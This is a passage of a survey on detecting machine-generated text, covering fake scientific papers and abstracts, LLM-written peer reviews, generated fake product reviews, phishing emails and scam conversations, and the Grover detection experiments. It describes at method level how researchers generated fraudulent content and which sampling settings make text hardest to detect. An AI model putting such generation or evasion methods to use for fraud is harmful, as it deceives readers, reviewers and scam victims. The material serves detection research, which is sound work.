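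SciDetect, a program that the publisher Springer released with Cyril Labbé's research group in 2015, uses this distance as a detector. It compares a new paper with a collection of generated papers and flags it if the distance to the nearest one is below a threshold. Labbé (2024), in *SciDetect*, puts the risk of error at less than 1 in 100,000. SCIgen is free, so the researchers could produce as many examples as they needed, but the method works only for generators represented in the collection.

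Springer paid for this work after learning in February 2014 that it had published 18 SCIgen articles, according to its announcement, *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers* (2015). Springer and IEEE, another large publisher, together withdrew more than 120 such papers, but others remained in circulation. A later detector searched the literature for word sequences typical of SCIgen and found 243 papers from 19 publishers, about 75 for every million papers in computing. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* reports that publishers had formally retracted 12 of these, silently removed 34, and still offered the other 197 without any warning. Some of the papers had genuine references inserted into their bibliographies, apparently to raise other people's citation counts.

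Paraphrasing software leaves a different trace because it replaces technical terms with odd synonyms, such as "fake neural organization" for "artificial neural network". In *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022) used 276 of these "tortured phrases" as search terms and found 1,694 suspect papers, which people then assess.

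Methods based on word counts can fail to separate generated text from real text when both use the same words about as often, as Labbé and colleagues had already noticed. They tested a program that picked each word based on the few words before it, using statistics from Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses. Its output was gibberish to a human reader, but the distance measure grouped it with the real speeches. Language models also take their vocabulary from real text, and their output is grammatical.

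### Fifty abstracts from ChatGPT

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, tested whether people and an existing detector could recognize machine-written medical abstracts. They did not train a detector. They took 50 abstracts from recent issues of five leading journals (Nature Medicine, JAMA, the New England Journal of Medicine, the BMJ and the Lancet). For each, they gave ChatGPT the title, journal name and a link to the article, and asked for an abstract in that journal's style. ChatGPT had to invent the results because it could not open the link and its training data ended in September 2021, while the articles dated from late 2022.

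ChatGPT invented plausible data. The numbers of patients in its abstracts correlated with those in the originals (0.76 on a logarithmic scale), because it gave common conditions such as hypertension larger studies than rare diseases. It was worse at formatting, and only eight of the 50 abstracts used the headings that the journal requires.

Four members of the research team, who were used to reading scientific abstracts, then judged 25 abstracts each. They knew that the set contained both real and fake abstracts, but not which were real.

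| | Judged generated | Judged original |
|---|---|---|
| 50 generated abstracts | 34 (68%) | 16 (32%) |
| 50 original abstracts | 7 (14%) | 43 (86%) |

The reviewers found the task surprisingly hard. They described the abstracts they suspected as vague and formulaic, but some of their clues, such as unusual spellings and trial registration numbers, were unreliable. Reviewers who are not expecting generated text would probably catch fewer generated abstracts.

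The detector was the GPT-2 Output Detector, which OpenAI had trained in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2, a much older model. It had an AUROC of 0.94. At the best threshold, it caught 86% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 6% of the originals. However, Gao and colleagues chose that threshold using the same 100 abstracts, and it was unusually low, at a "fake" score of 1.46%. At least a quarter of the generated abstracts scored below 13%, so a user who flagged only scores above 50% would have missed them. The detector's scores were no higher for the abstracts that the reviewers caught than for those they missed, which suggests that it relied on different clues than they did.

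The researchers also ran the abstracts through two plagiarism checkers. These found little matching text in the generated abstracts, because ChatGPT had written new text, but a lot in the originals, because they were already published.

The study is small, and Gao and colleagues say it probably underestimates what ChatGPT could do because they used only its first answer to a single form of request. It also covers only the simplest case, in which a machine wrote the whole abstract and made up all the results.

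### Polished and mixed abstracts

*CHEAT* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built for training detectors, includes abstracts that are only partly machine-written. The researchers collected 15,395 computer-science abstracts from IEEE's online library and used ChatGPT to produce 35,304 more in three ways. ChatGPT wrote some from a paper's title and keywords alone and produced others by polishing human abstracts. To make the third kind, which mixes human and machine text, the researchers randomly put some of the original human sentences back into polished versions.

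They first tested five existing detectors and then trained new ones on each kind of abstract. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors: the one Gao and colleagues used, the best of the five existing ones, and the best new one, which is based on PubMedBERT, a language model for medical text.

| Detector | Written from title and keywords | Polished | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
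| Best existing detector | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on CHEAT | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.88 |

None of the existing detectors did much better than guessing on polished text. Training on CHEAT almost solved this, at least for abstracts from one field polished by one model. The mixed abstracts remained harder, and two of the five newly trained detectors scored 0.60 or less on them despite being nearly perfect on the polished ones. Yu and colleagues concluded that abstracts written entirely by ChatGPT are less worrying than those with human involvement.

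### What an authorship label misses

Detecting abstracts polished by ChatGPT is of doubtful value for finding fraudulent research, because polishing normally leaves the study and its results unchanged. CHEAT nevertheless puts polished abstracts in the same class as abstracts whose results ChatGPT made up.

Suppose two researchers submit abstracts about a blood-pressure drug. The first ran a trial with 120 patients and found that the drug lowered blood pressure by 4 points more than a placebo. English is not her first language, so she has a language model polish her draft, and she checks that the numbers are unchanged. The second never ran a trial, but he writes an abstract without a language model, claiming that the drug lowered blood pressure by 11 points in 400 patients. A perfect machine-text detector would flag the first abstract and pass the second.

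A misinformation detector would struggle to tell a true abstract from an invented one, because neither contains the evidence needed to judge it. A fact-checker can compare a news story about a council vote with the minutes or other reports, but the evidence for a new clinical trial's findings is the researchers' own data, which readers of an abstract rarely see. Dataset builders therefore need that data, or the outcome of a misconduct investigation, to label human-written abstracts as true or invented.

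### The DAGPap competitions

In 2022, the scientific publisher Elsevier organized a competition for researchers to build detectors for machine-generated papers. *Overview of the DagPap22 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Kashnitsky, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's dataset of 5,327 training excerpts and 21,310 test excerpts, about 69% of them labeled "fake". Most sources of the fake excerpts are real abstracts that software had summarized or paraphrased, or new text that a language model wrote from an abstract's first sentence.

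The label is less certain for another source, retracted articles in the journal Microprocessors and Microsystems, where earlier investigators had found many tortured phrases. The organizers labeled excerpts from these articles fake because they were probably machine-generated. *How I helped organize the COLING track*, an organizer's account, says that Elsevier staff found traces of plagiarism in most of the journal's retracted papers, so some of the excerpts labeled fake may be plagiarized human writing.

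The task was very easy. Both teams that published reports in the workshop proceedings had F1 scores above 99%. Even a simple classifier based on word counts caught all the summaries from one of the two sets of abstracts and 99.9% of those from the other, probably because most of the summaries opened with stock phrases such as "This paper is focused on". But it also wrongly flagged about 43% of the genuine excerpts.

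In *SynSciPass*, the winner, Domenic Rosati (2022), showed that the top score did not carry over to other data. He built a second dataset of 110,474 passages, about 90% of them human-written, and the F1 of the detector trained on the competition data fell from 99.6% to 31.4% on it. His labels record whether the tool that produced a passage was used for free generation, paraphrasing or translation, so an editor could treat a translated passage differently from a wholly generated one.

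Rosati also tested the detectors on 1,000 human-written English passages and 1,000 passages that Google Translate had produced from Spanish originals. The competition detector did no better than guessing, with an F1 of 52%. A detector trained on SynSciPass reached 66%, but flagging every passage would have scored 67%. It caught 94.5% of the translations, but only half of its flags were correct, which means that it also flagged about 94% of the human passages. Rosati judged none of these detectors safe for publishers to use.

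Elsevier changed the text and the task for its 2024 competition. *Overview of the DagPap24 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Chamezopoulos, Herrmannova et al., 2024) describes a dataset of 30,000 full articles with about a quarter of the text altered. In randomly chosen stretches, software replaced most words with synonyms, a small language model summarized the text, or ChatGPT paraphrased it. Detectors had to label each word as human-written or as the product of one of these three methods. The organizers' best baseline had an F1 of 87%, but the top four teams again exceeded 99%. Chamezopoulos and colleagues took this as evidence that representative training data is difficult to create, rather than as a sign that the problem was solved.

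The altered passages all come from real articles, and no step was meant to invent a finding. The competition therefore tests whether a detector can find machine-edited passages, including edits that many journals would allow. *AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task* (2025) extended this kind of competition to Russian abstracts and tested detectors on subjects and language models that were not in the training data.

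### Generating whole papers

Recent datasets contain complete papers, and one of them is built around invented results. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, consider tables the important part of a fake paper because they are the evidence for its claims. They grouped recent papers on language technology by subject and gave the abstracts from one group to a language model, which filled in a template for a new paper, including tables of results. The generated papers cite real work and compare real methods, but nobody ran the experiments. The dataset, FabTab, has 1,173 generated papers and 1,215 human-written ones on similar subjects. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 of the tables had an AUROC of only 0.66.

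The detector compares two parts of the same table. A language model computes the perplexity of the wording (the headings and row labels) and, separately, that of the digits. With d as the perplexity of the digits minus that of the wording, the main feature is

mismatch = sign(d) × log(1 + |d|)

A generator can easily copy the headings of a typical table, so the wording looks similar in real and invented tables. The digits are harder to imitate, and a high mismatch means these digits are unusual for a table with such ordinary headings. The detector also checks whether neighbouring numbers are arithmetically related, which is more common in real tables, for example because one number gives another's improvement over a baseline.

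The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o, which had generated its training examples, and 0.883 on papers by the newer GPT-5.2. FabTab is closer to detecting fraud than anything in CHEAT or DAGPap, because every generated table is invented. But it has no tables invented by people, and no machine-written papers with real results. The detector may have learned how language models make up numbers, which might not help against a human fraudster. The human papers also had to be recent, so some of their authors had probably used language models too.

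Many papers in SciSlopBench report real experiments. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) uses 143 papers from FARS, a system that runs its own experiments and writes up the results, and 247 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI. It matches each with a human-written paper on the same problem. The study measures how well a paper fits together rather than judging its prose. It looks for six weaknesses, such as sections and figures that no other section mentions, citations that the text never relates to other work, and results without a concrete example.

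The combined score identified the machine-written paper in 85.9% of pairs. Binoculars, a detector that compares how well two language models predict a text, did so in 68.7%, and language models acting as reviewers did so in at most 68.5%. The comparison is not entirely fair to the machine-written papers, because every human paper had been accepted at a leading venue. Oh and colleagues found that their score also separates rejected from accepted conference papers in every year from 2017 to 2025. Most of those years came before AI systems could write whole papers, so the score partly measures weak writing, whether by people or machines.

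### Peer reviews

Authorship labels are better suited to peer reviews than to papers. A conference chooses reviewers for their expertise, so a reviewer who has a language model write the whole assessment hasn't provided that expertise, even if everything in the review is correct.

*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of these datasets. It has 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to two leading AI conferences, half written by people and half by five language models. The researchers gave the models the conference's guidelines and review form. They also specified the verdict of a corresponding human review, so that a detector could not rely on differences in how often people and machines recommend acceptance. The human reviews in their main tests all date from before ChatGPT's release.

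The researchers tested 18 existing detectors and a new method called Anchor. Anchor has a language model write its own review of the submitted paper, then flags the review under test if the two are too similar in meaning. Because a false accusation could damage a reviewer's reputation, they set thresholds that keep false positive rates very low. The table shows the share of machine-written reviews caught by Anchor and by Binoculars, the best of the existing detectors.

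| Reviews written by | Binoculars, 0.1% false positives | Anchor, 0.1% | Binoculars, 1% | Anchor, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 64% | 45% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 60% | 86% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 60% | 77% | 82% |

None of the other 17 existing detectors caught more than 20% at either setting. Anchor's advantage is greatest for GPT-4o, possibly because the content of machine reviews is generic. In a sample of 32 reviews, the human ones usually mentioned particular sections, tables or results, while GPT-4o's reviews repeated similar general criticisms and never cited specific earlier work.

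Yu, Luo and colleagues also had a model edit human reviews to four degrees. At the 1% setting, Anchor and Binoculars both flagged fewer than 10% of the reviews at the three lighter levels. At the heaviest level, Anchor flagged 82% and Binoculars 26%. These reviewers had formed their own judgments of the papers, so a conference that allows help with writing might consider many of those flags mistakes.

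Other datasets vary the amount or kind of machine involvement. *Gen-Review* (2025) has 81,000 generated reviews, covering every submission to one conference from 2018 to 2025. The reviews were generated with instructions to be positive, negative or neutral, and the paper reports that detectors could still recognize machine-written reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) has 3,065 human reviews, 6,768 generated ones and 12,332 that language models refined from human drafts. It treats these as three classes, so a detector can learn to distinguish a refined review from a generated one.

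*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses 48,156 reviews at five levels of human involvement. At one level, the reviewer writes the review and a model polishes it, which some conferences allow. At another, the reviewer skims the paper, notes a few points and has a model expand them, which those conferences forbid. The paper concludes that current detectors cannot separate permitted from forbidden use well enough to enforce these policies.

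## Producing fake reviews, phishing emails and scam conversations

Fraudulent messages give a detector less evidence than fake news, which a fact-checker can compare with other reports. A product review typically has 30 to 100 words, according to *Benchmarking of LLM Detection* (2024). A fake one is false mainly because its writer never used the product, which a detector can't tell from the text. Phishing emails imitate messages from a trusted sender to get one reader to take a single action, such as opening an attachment or giving away a password. A genuine request to confirm payroll details and a fraudulent one may use the same words and differ only in who sent them and where the link leads.

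Real samples are also hard to obtain, because most are in private inboxes or company records. *Combat AI With AI* (Gambetti and Han, 2023) cites figures showing that Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, filtered out 4.3 million of 19.6 million reviews as suspicious. Yelp's algorithm is secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of those were really fake. Employers rarely publish their staff's email. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to privacy, operational sensitivity and institutional restrictions. The public collections are old or one-sided. The best-known set of office email, from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, has no phishing in it, while the Nazario collection has only phishing. A detector trained on the two together might just learn to recognize Enron email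 instead of phishing.

### Fake reviews with a chosen sentiment

Someone who wants to raise a product's rating needs positive reviews, but GPT-2 has no setting for sentiment. Earlier generators wrote a review from keywords and then replaced some words to fit the product. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) used a whole genuine review as the starting point and left the output unedited.

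Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (OpenAI first reported 117 million), by continuing its training on a narrower kind of text. They trained one copy on 3.6 million Amazon reviews for two weeks and another on 560,000 Yelp reviews for five days. They then gave the model a genuine review, and it wrote a new one that continued or loosely paraphrased the original. A classifier that could tell positive reviews from negative ones with 96% accuracy discarded any output whose sentiment differed from the original's. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, to test its own detector.

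The final sentiment filter was necessary because only about two-thirds of the generated reviews had the same sentiment as the original. Fine-tuning had raised the share slightly, from 62% to 67% for Amazon and from 64% to 68% for Yelp. The filter did not check whether a review was still about the same product. In one published example, given a complaint about a torn shirt, a different model in the study generated one about a restaurant.

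Eighty volunteers rated the fluency of real and generated reviews on a five-point scale. The fine-tuned model's Amazon reviews scored higher than the real ones (3.23 versus 2.95), and its Yelp reviews scored slightly lower (3.30 versus 3.49). The volunteers also tried to pick the one real review out of four. They succeeded 25.9% of the time for Amazon and 28.3% for Yelp, when guessing would give 25%. However, they saw only the first three sentences of each review, so the generated reviews had little room to go off topic.

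Software seemed to do much better. Grover caught 97% of the Amazon fakes and 87% of the Yelp fakes, but the paper gives no false positive rate. Adelani and colleagues also tried GLTR, a tool that shows how likely a language model would have been to choose each word. On average, 1.7% of the words in the Amazon fakes fell outside the model's 1,000 most likely choices, compared with 4.3% in the genuine reviews. The researchers calculated that a cut-off at 4% would detect fakes with 92% accuracy for Amazon and 84% for Yelp. They gave no separate figure for genuine reviews, and the cut-off could wrongly flag many of them because the Amazon average is only slightly above it.

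### Later review collections

*MAiDE-up* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2024) contains 10,000 real hotel reviews from Booking.com and 10,000 generated by GPT-4. Both halves cover the same ten languages and ten cities, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The prompts gave GPT-4 a hotel's name, a language, a sentiment and real reviews as examples. Generating all 10,000 reviews cost between $250 and $300. Native speakers read about 100 generated reviews in each language. They found nonsensical phrases in some Chinese reviews and an overly formal tone in Romanian, Korean and Spanish.

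A detector trained on 16,000 of the reviews classified 94.8% of the rest correctly. With only 200 training reviews, its accuracy was 76.6%. Ten native speakers who judged a sample of 200 reviews, half of them generated, were right 71.5% of the time. The detector had the most difficulty with English and Korean and the least with German and Romanian. Ignat and colleagues relied on Booking.com's moderation to keep human-written fakes out of the real half, and the collection contains no labeled examples of such fakes. A detector trained on it therefore learns to identify machine-generated text, and could classify a fake review written by a hotel's owner as real.

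A machine-written review can be honest if a real guest had the model write up their notes. Without such a guest, the review describes an experience nobody had, and Ignat and colleagues cite two earlier studies that call machine-written reviews inherently deceptive. The reviews in *Combat AI With AI* closely resemble ones written up from a guest's notes. Gambetti and Han took 12,000 reviews by Yelp's "elite" users, whom the site vets, and had GPT-3 write a new review from each. The new versions often keep the diner's opinion. In one example, a complaint about bland soup becomes a more polished complaint about the same soup. The label "fake" is correct if a stranger posts that review, but not if the diner asked for the rewrite.

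The researchers' best detector was 95.5% accurate on reviews from the same collection, while 80 people who tried to pick the generated review from each pair were right 57% of the time. The researchers then ran the detector on 131,266 reviews by ordinary users that Yelp's filter had let through. It flagged 8.48% at the threshold that had worked best in validation, but only 0.10% at a threshold of 0.99. Nobody knows which of these reviews were machine-written. The detector's published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 4% on the test collection. At that rate, false alarms would make up about half of the 8.48% flagged on Yelp.

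Gambetti and Han (2024) repeated the exercise with GPT-4 Turbo in *AiGen-FoodReview* and added generated photographs. This time they excluded the 11,000 source reviews from the authentic class, so that no detector would see a generated review in one class and its original in the other. Their best detector, which used both text and images, scored 99.8% on the 20,144 review-image pairs. A generated review cost less than one cent, compared with a reported $18 for a fake review bought from a person.

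High scores like these come from detectors trained on text from the same generator they are tested on. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor language models could tell 25 real Amazon reviews from 25 generated ones. The real reviews were short, averaging 36 words. The study points to purchase verification as another defense, and a platform can check its sales records no matter how well a review is written.

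### Phishing emails

Language models can write phishing emails in any quantity, but the emails tend to be stereotyped. *SecureNet* (2024) generated 80 phishing and 40 honest emails and found that the phishing ones were short, always urgent and mostly about account security, and often contained placeholders where a company's name should be. A detector could learn to recognize these patterns instead of fraud. Dataset builders have tried to prevent this by starting from invented people, real emails, or pairs of matched messages.

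In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent user profiles and then write phishing and honest emails to suit them. The resulting collection has about 16,000 emails. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) report in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* that conventional detectors trained on older collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on this one. Because the honest emails had changed as well as the phishing, the drop does not prove that machine-written phishing is harder to catch.

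Toth and colleagues started with 3,300 real emails, which they divided into phishing, spam (unwanted advertising) and valid mail. Volunteers had donated 300 of them from personal and company inboxes, and the rest came from public collections. A language model rewrote each email twice at each of three lengths, once with well-known organizations and once with made-up ones, producing 19,800 new emails. The model had to preserve the original's purpose, and each rewrite kept the original's label.

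Inheriting labels saves a lot of work but also copies mistakes. A detector repeatedly classified one email labeled as phishing in the Nazario collection as not phishing, and the researchers found that it was a genuine inquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Its six rewrites had the same wrong label, so the researchers corrected all seven labels in the published dataset.

The collection contains both original emails and machine rewrites of them, so Toth and colleagues could compare how well detectors handle each. They tested two language models as detectors without training them on the data. Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the rewrites than on the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was equally accurate or up to two points better. The test doesn't measure whether training on the rewrites would help a filter catch real phishing.

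Winokur and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories invented an energy company called Nebulon and used ChatGPT 5.2 to generate its emails. The model produced one pair at a time, an honest email and a phishing email about the same situation, such as a travel update or a shared document. The researchers reviewed and often revised each pair before requesting the next. Several team members then tried to classify the emails and flagged any that seemed unrealistic, repetitive or ambiguous. They removed 23 of the 169 candidates, some because an address meant to be suspicious looked as if it could be genuine.

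The remaining 146 emails share many of the features that companies teach their staff to look for:

| Feature | Honest emails (77) | Phishing emails (69) |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 52% | 67% |
| Attachment | 25% | 28% |
| Generic greeting | 45% | 61% |
| Urgent language | 10% | 62% |
| Sender outside the company | 18% | 74% |
| Request for personal information | 6% | 32% |

Thirty people took a short training course and then classified the emails. They were right about 88.8% of the honest emails and 74.7% of the phishing emails, or 82.1% overall. Each additional feature from the table made phishing easier to recognize but also made people more likely to reject an honest email.

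The best classifier was 96.5% accurate. Accuracy was almost as high (95.9%) when it used only the words of the sender, subject and body, and fell to 75.4% when it used only the six features. ChatGPT had drafted both the phishing and the office emails, so the classifier could not tell them apart by recognizing machine writing. It may still have learned differences that are specific to the way ChatGPT writes the two kinds of email. The test emails all came from the same small collection, and Winokur and colleagues did not test the classifier on real phishing.

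### Scam conversations

A scammer may spend weeks pretending to be a romantic partner or an employer before asking for money, and each message may look harmless on its own. Detectors for these scams must be trained on whole conversations, which victims have little reason to publish.

For *ScamGPT-J* (2024), researchers collected real conversations by replying to scammers who had texted them, but got too few to fine-tune a language model. So they had GPT-4 write 90 conversations about fake authorities, jobs, romances and investments, and GPT-3.5 write ten variants of each with different names and styles. Discarding poor output left 902 conversations. The same collection appears in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), which describes the real chats as mainly source material for the generated ones and cites both privacy and scarcity as reasons for generating conversations.

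Other builders have one language model play the scammer and another the victim. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes 3,201 smishing (text-message phishing) conversations made this way, about 400 for each of eight kinds of scam, with simulated victims aged 65 to 85. Each conversation is labeled with how it ended. An audit found that 49.8% of the initial labels were wrong, and the researchers changed 1,594 of them. A smaller problem is that the published average of 16.2 turns per conversation doesn't match the published total of 25,643 turns, which works out to about eight per conversation. One of the figures may count an exchange between the two speakers as a single turn.

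The outcome of a scam conversation is harder to label correctly than the type of scam, because researchers choose the type before the conversation starts, while whether the victim gives in depends on what the models write. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which uses dialogues in English and Chinese, the model playing the scammer labels the outcome as a success or failure at the end. Two trained annotators then read the whole conversation and correct the label where the text contradicts it.

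Even with correct outcome labels, the 3,201 smishing conversations aren't a complete training set for a filter, because all of them are scams. A developer has to find honest conversations elsewhere. If real people wrote those, the filter can separate the two classes just by detecting whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

There is little evidence yet on how well training on generated conversations prepares a filter for real fraud. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) cites one encouraging case, in which adding synthetic transcripts to the training data substantially improved accuracy on Korean voice-phishing data. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) uses a test set called ConScamBench-278, in which most of the scams come from real sources and ChatGPT 5.4 wrote 18 deliberately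 difficult ones. The researchers do not treat those 18 as natural examples, and they also test their detector on a separate collection of real romance fraud.

### When honest companies also write with a model

Many filters could treat machine authorship as a warning sign. *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (2024) reports that classifiers accurately distinguished machine-written phishing both from ordinary email and from scams written by people. The second result suggests that the classifiers were responding to style, since both kinds of message were fraudulent. Barracuda, which sells email security, calls machine authorship a potentially valuable indicator for a spam or phishing filter in *the email turing test* (2024), but acknowledges that colleagues and friends use language models too.

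Machine-written text is a weaker sign of phishing when more honest senders use models. If a is the share of phishing emails that are machine-written and b is the share of honest emails that are, learning that an email is machine-written multiplies the odds that it is phishing by a/b. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 emails are phishing and a is 80%. If b is 5%, there are 80 machine-written phishing emails and 495 machine-written honest ones, so about 14% of machine-written mail is phishing. If b rises to 60%, there are 5,940 machine-written honest emails and the share falls to 1.3%, barely above the 1% for all email. A filter that had learned to block machine-written mail would then block more than half of all honest messages, including a bank's real fraud warnings if the bank drafts them with a model.

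A filter is most likely to mistake machine authorship for a sign of phishing when its training set pairs machine-written phishing with old, human-written office mail. The remedy is to include legitimate machine-written mail, as Winokur and colleagues and Toth and colleagues do. Toth and colleagues' collection has six machine rewrites for every real email, whether phishing or legitimate, so a filter trained on it would gain little from detecting machine authorship and would have to rely on other features.

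Detectors can use information about the sender and links as well as the email's text. When Toth and colleagues gave Gemini only the subject and body, it labeled 398 valid emails as phishing. When they added the sender, web addresses and attachment names, it mislabeled 215. Without these details, Qwen wrongly flagged only 29 valid emails, but it passed 1,190 phishing emails as valid, compared with 33 for Gemini.

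Part of Gemini's improvement may come from how the researchers built the dataset. A language model supplied many of the web addresses, following a rule that phishing emails must use invented or lookalike domains while valid emails could use a company's real domain. Real phishing doesn't always follow that rule. In lateral phishing, for example, the attacker writes from a hijacked account inside the organization, so the sender's address is genuine. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) tested machine-written messages of this kind over 11 months at a university with about 9,000 staff. The researchers then developed a detector for the messages that the university's existing filter had missed, and it reached an F1 of 99%. That figure doesn't cover messages that hijackers write themselves.

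## What a detector learns from generated text

A phishing filter can learn to detect machine writing instead of fraud because machine writing often differs measurably from human writing. In 2019, two groups studied how classifiers pick up those differences. Zellers and colleagues trained classifiers on articles generated by Grover, and OpenAI trained others on text from GPT-2. Both generators are now obsolete, so the accuracy figures are only of historical interest, but later work still builds on the two groups' explanations.

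### The Grover experiment

Zellers and colleagues trained detectors, which they called discriminators, to tell one generator's output from human text. The machine class was 10,000 Grover-generated versions of articles from April 2019, and the human class was another 10,000 articles from that month. The researchers used 5,000 articles from each class for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 4,000 for the final test.

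Grover's developers turned it into a discriminator by putting a special token at the end of each article. The numbers the model computes at that token depend on everything before it, and one extra layer converts them into a label of "human" or "machine". They adapted GPT-2 in the same way. They also tried BERT, a language model that uses the words on both sides of each position and usually does well at classification. BERT could read only 512 tokens at a time, so they extended the limit to 1,024 and trained it further on RealNews. The simplest discriminator, FastText, uses only words and short word sequences.

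Some values of p make generated text harder to detect. For each pair of generator and discriminator, the researchers tried six values from 0.9 to 1 and reported the test accuracy at the hardest one, where guessing would score 50%.

| Discriminator (parameters) | Articles by Grover-Mega | Articles by Grover-Large | Articles by Grover-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega (1.5 billion) | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
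| Grover-Large (355 million) | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT-Large (340 million) | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover-Base (124 million) | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| FastText (11 million) | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

A Grover discriminator's accuracy depended heavily on the generator's relative size. It was about 90% against a generator of the same size, at least 98% against a smaller one, and at most 81% against a larger one.

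The paper's abstract compares 92% accuracy for Grover with 73% for the best other discriminators. The 92% is Grover-Mega's score on articles it generated. The 73% doesn't match any result in the table for those articles, where the best score by another model is GPT-2's 70.1%. The comparison also exaggerates Grover's advantage, because Grover-Mega has more than four times as many parameters as its largest rival. Grover-Large, which is about the same size as the rivals, leads GPT-2 by 9 percentage points, and the other 12 points of Grover-Mega's lead come from its size.

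With more training examples, Grover's accuracy rose to as much as 98%. A Grover discriminator trained on Grover's articles also recognized news written by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. All these figures measure how accurately the detectors distinguished machine-written from human-written news. A conference reviewer of the paper by Zellers and colleagues objected that it blurred the difference between machine-written and untruthful news, and was disappointed that it didn't test for truthfulness.

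### Pairs of articles and scarce examples

In the results above, the discriminator judged one article at a time. Zellers and colleagues also ran a paired test, in which it received a real article and a generated one with the same headline, date and other details. It only had to give the generated article the higher "machine" score. Suppose the real article scores 0.6 and the generated one 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the discriminator wrongly flags the real article when judging it alone, but it gets the paired test right.

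Grover-Mega's accuracy on its own articles rose from 91.6% to 98.8% in the paired test, and BERT-Large's rose from 68.0% to 75.3%. The researchers took this to mean that discriminators have trouble scoring articles on a consistent scale. Paired accuracy resembles AUROC, which also measures how often a fake text scores higher than a genuine one, but the paired texts share a headline. A platform that checks incoming articles has no matching real article to compare each one with, so the single-article results are more relevant to it.

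Platforms are also unlikely to have 5,000 examples from the exact generator they face. In a further experiment, the adversary used Grover-Mega with p = 0.96, and the defender did not know p. The defender had only a few Grover-Mega articles and filled the rest of the 5,000 with articles from a smaller Grover, each sampled with a random p between 0.9 and 1. With 16 to 256 Grover-Mega articles and the rest from Grover-Large, accuracy was about 78%. Without the Grover-Large articles, it stayed around 50%. As the number of Grover-Mega articles increased, accuracy approached 92%.

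A defender can therefore make a useful start with a weaker generator that is similar to the adversary's. But Grover-Large was very similar to the adversary's generator, with the same training articles and the same method of generating text, so the experiment doesn't show that an unrelated generator would help as much.

### Drift and the missing tail

Zellers and colleagues proposed that two opposite faults make generated text recognizable. One is drift. During training, Grover predicts the next token of a human-written article, but when it generates an article, it continues from its own earlier tokens. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. An odd word makes the text a little less like the training data, which makes further odd words more likely.

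To look for drift, the researchers used Grover-Mega to compute the perplexity of articles at each position. When the generator could sample any word (p = 1), its articles had higher perplexity than human-written ones, and the gap grew as the articles went on. Sampling with p = 0.96 lowered the perplexity and limited its growth.

However, lowering p causes the other fault, a missing tail. At p = 0.96, the generator never uses the least likely words, which together hold up to 4% of the probability at each step. People do use such words now and then. If a human writer's next word falls within the likeliest 96% with a probability of 0.96, the chance that all n words of a text do so is 0.96ⁿ:

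- for 100 words, 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%
- for 500 words, 0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000014, or about one in a billion

Text generated at p = 0.96 never contains a word from the tail, however long the text is. A detector with the generator's exact probabilities could therefore check for such words. Finding even one would rule out unedited output from that generator, and a long article with none would almost certainly be machine-written.

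The formula assumes that each word independently has the same 4% chance of falling in the tail. In real writing, unlikely words may cluster, for example in a passage full of names, so more passages would contain no unlikely words. The 4% is also slightly too high, because the words that top-p sampling keeps usually have a total probability somewhat above p.

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often this happens in human text. Averaged over five openly available models, 3.9% of human-written tokens fell outside the set at p = 0.95 and 8.0% at p = 0.9, compared with the 5% and 10% assumed in the formula. At p = 0.95, using the measured rate raises the chance of finding no excluded token in a 100-token text from 0.6% to about 1.9%. For a 500-token text, the chance is close to zero at either rate. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that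 the rate for single tokens doesn't determine the chance for a whole passage, because one exclusion can depend on another.

The two faults explain why detection was hardest at intermediate values of p. As p falls from 1, the text drifts less but lacks more of the tail words that people use. Zellers and colleagues found that discriminators did worst on Grover-Mega's articles when p was between about 0.94 and 0.98.

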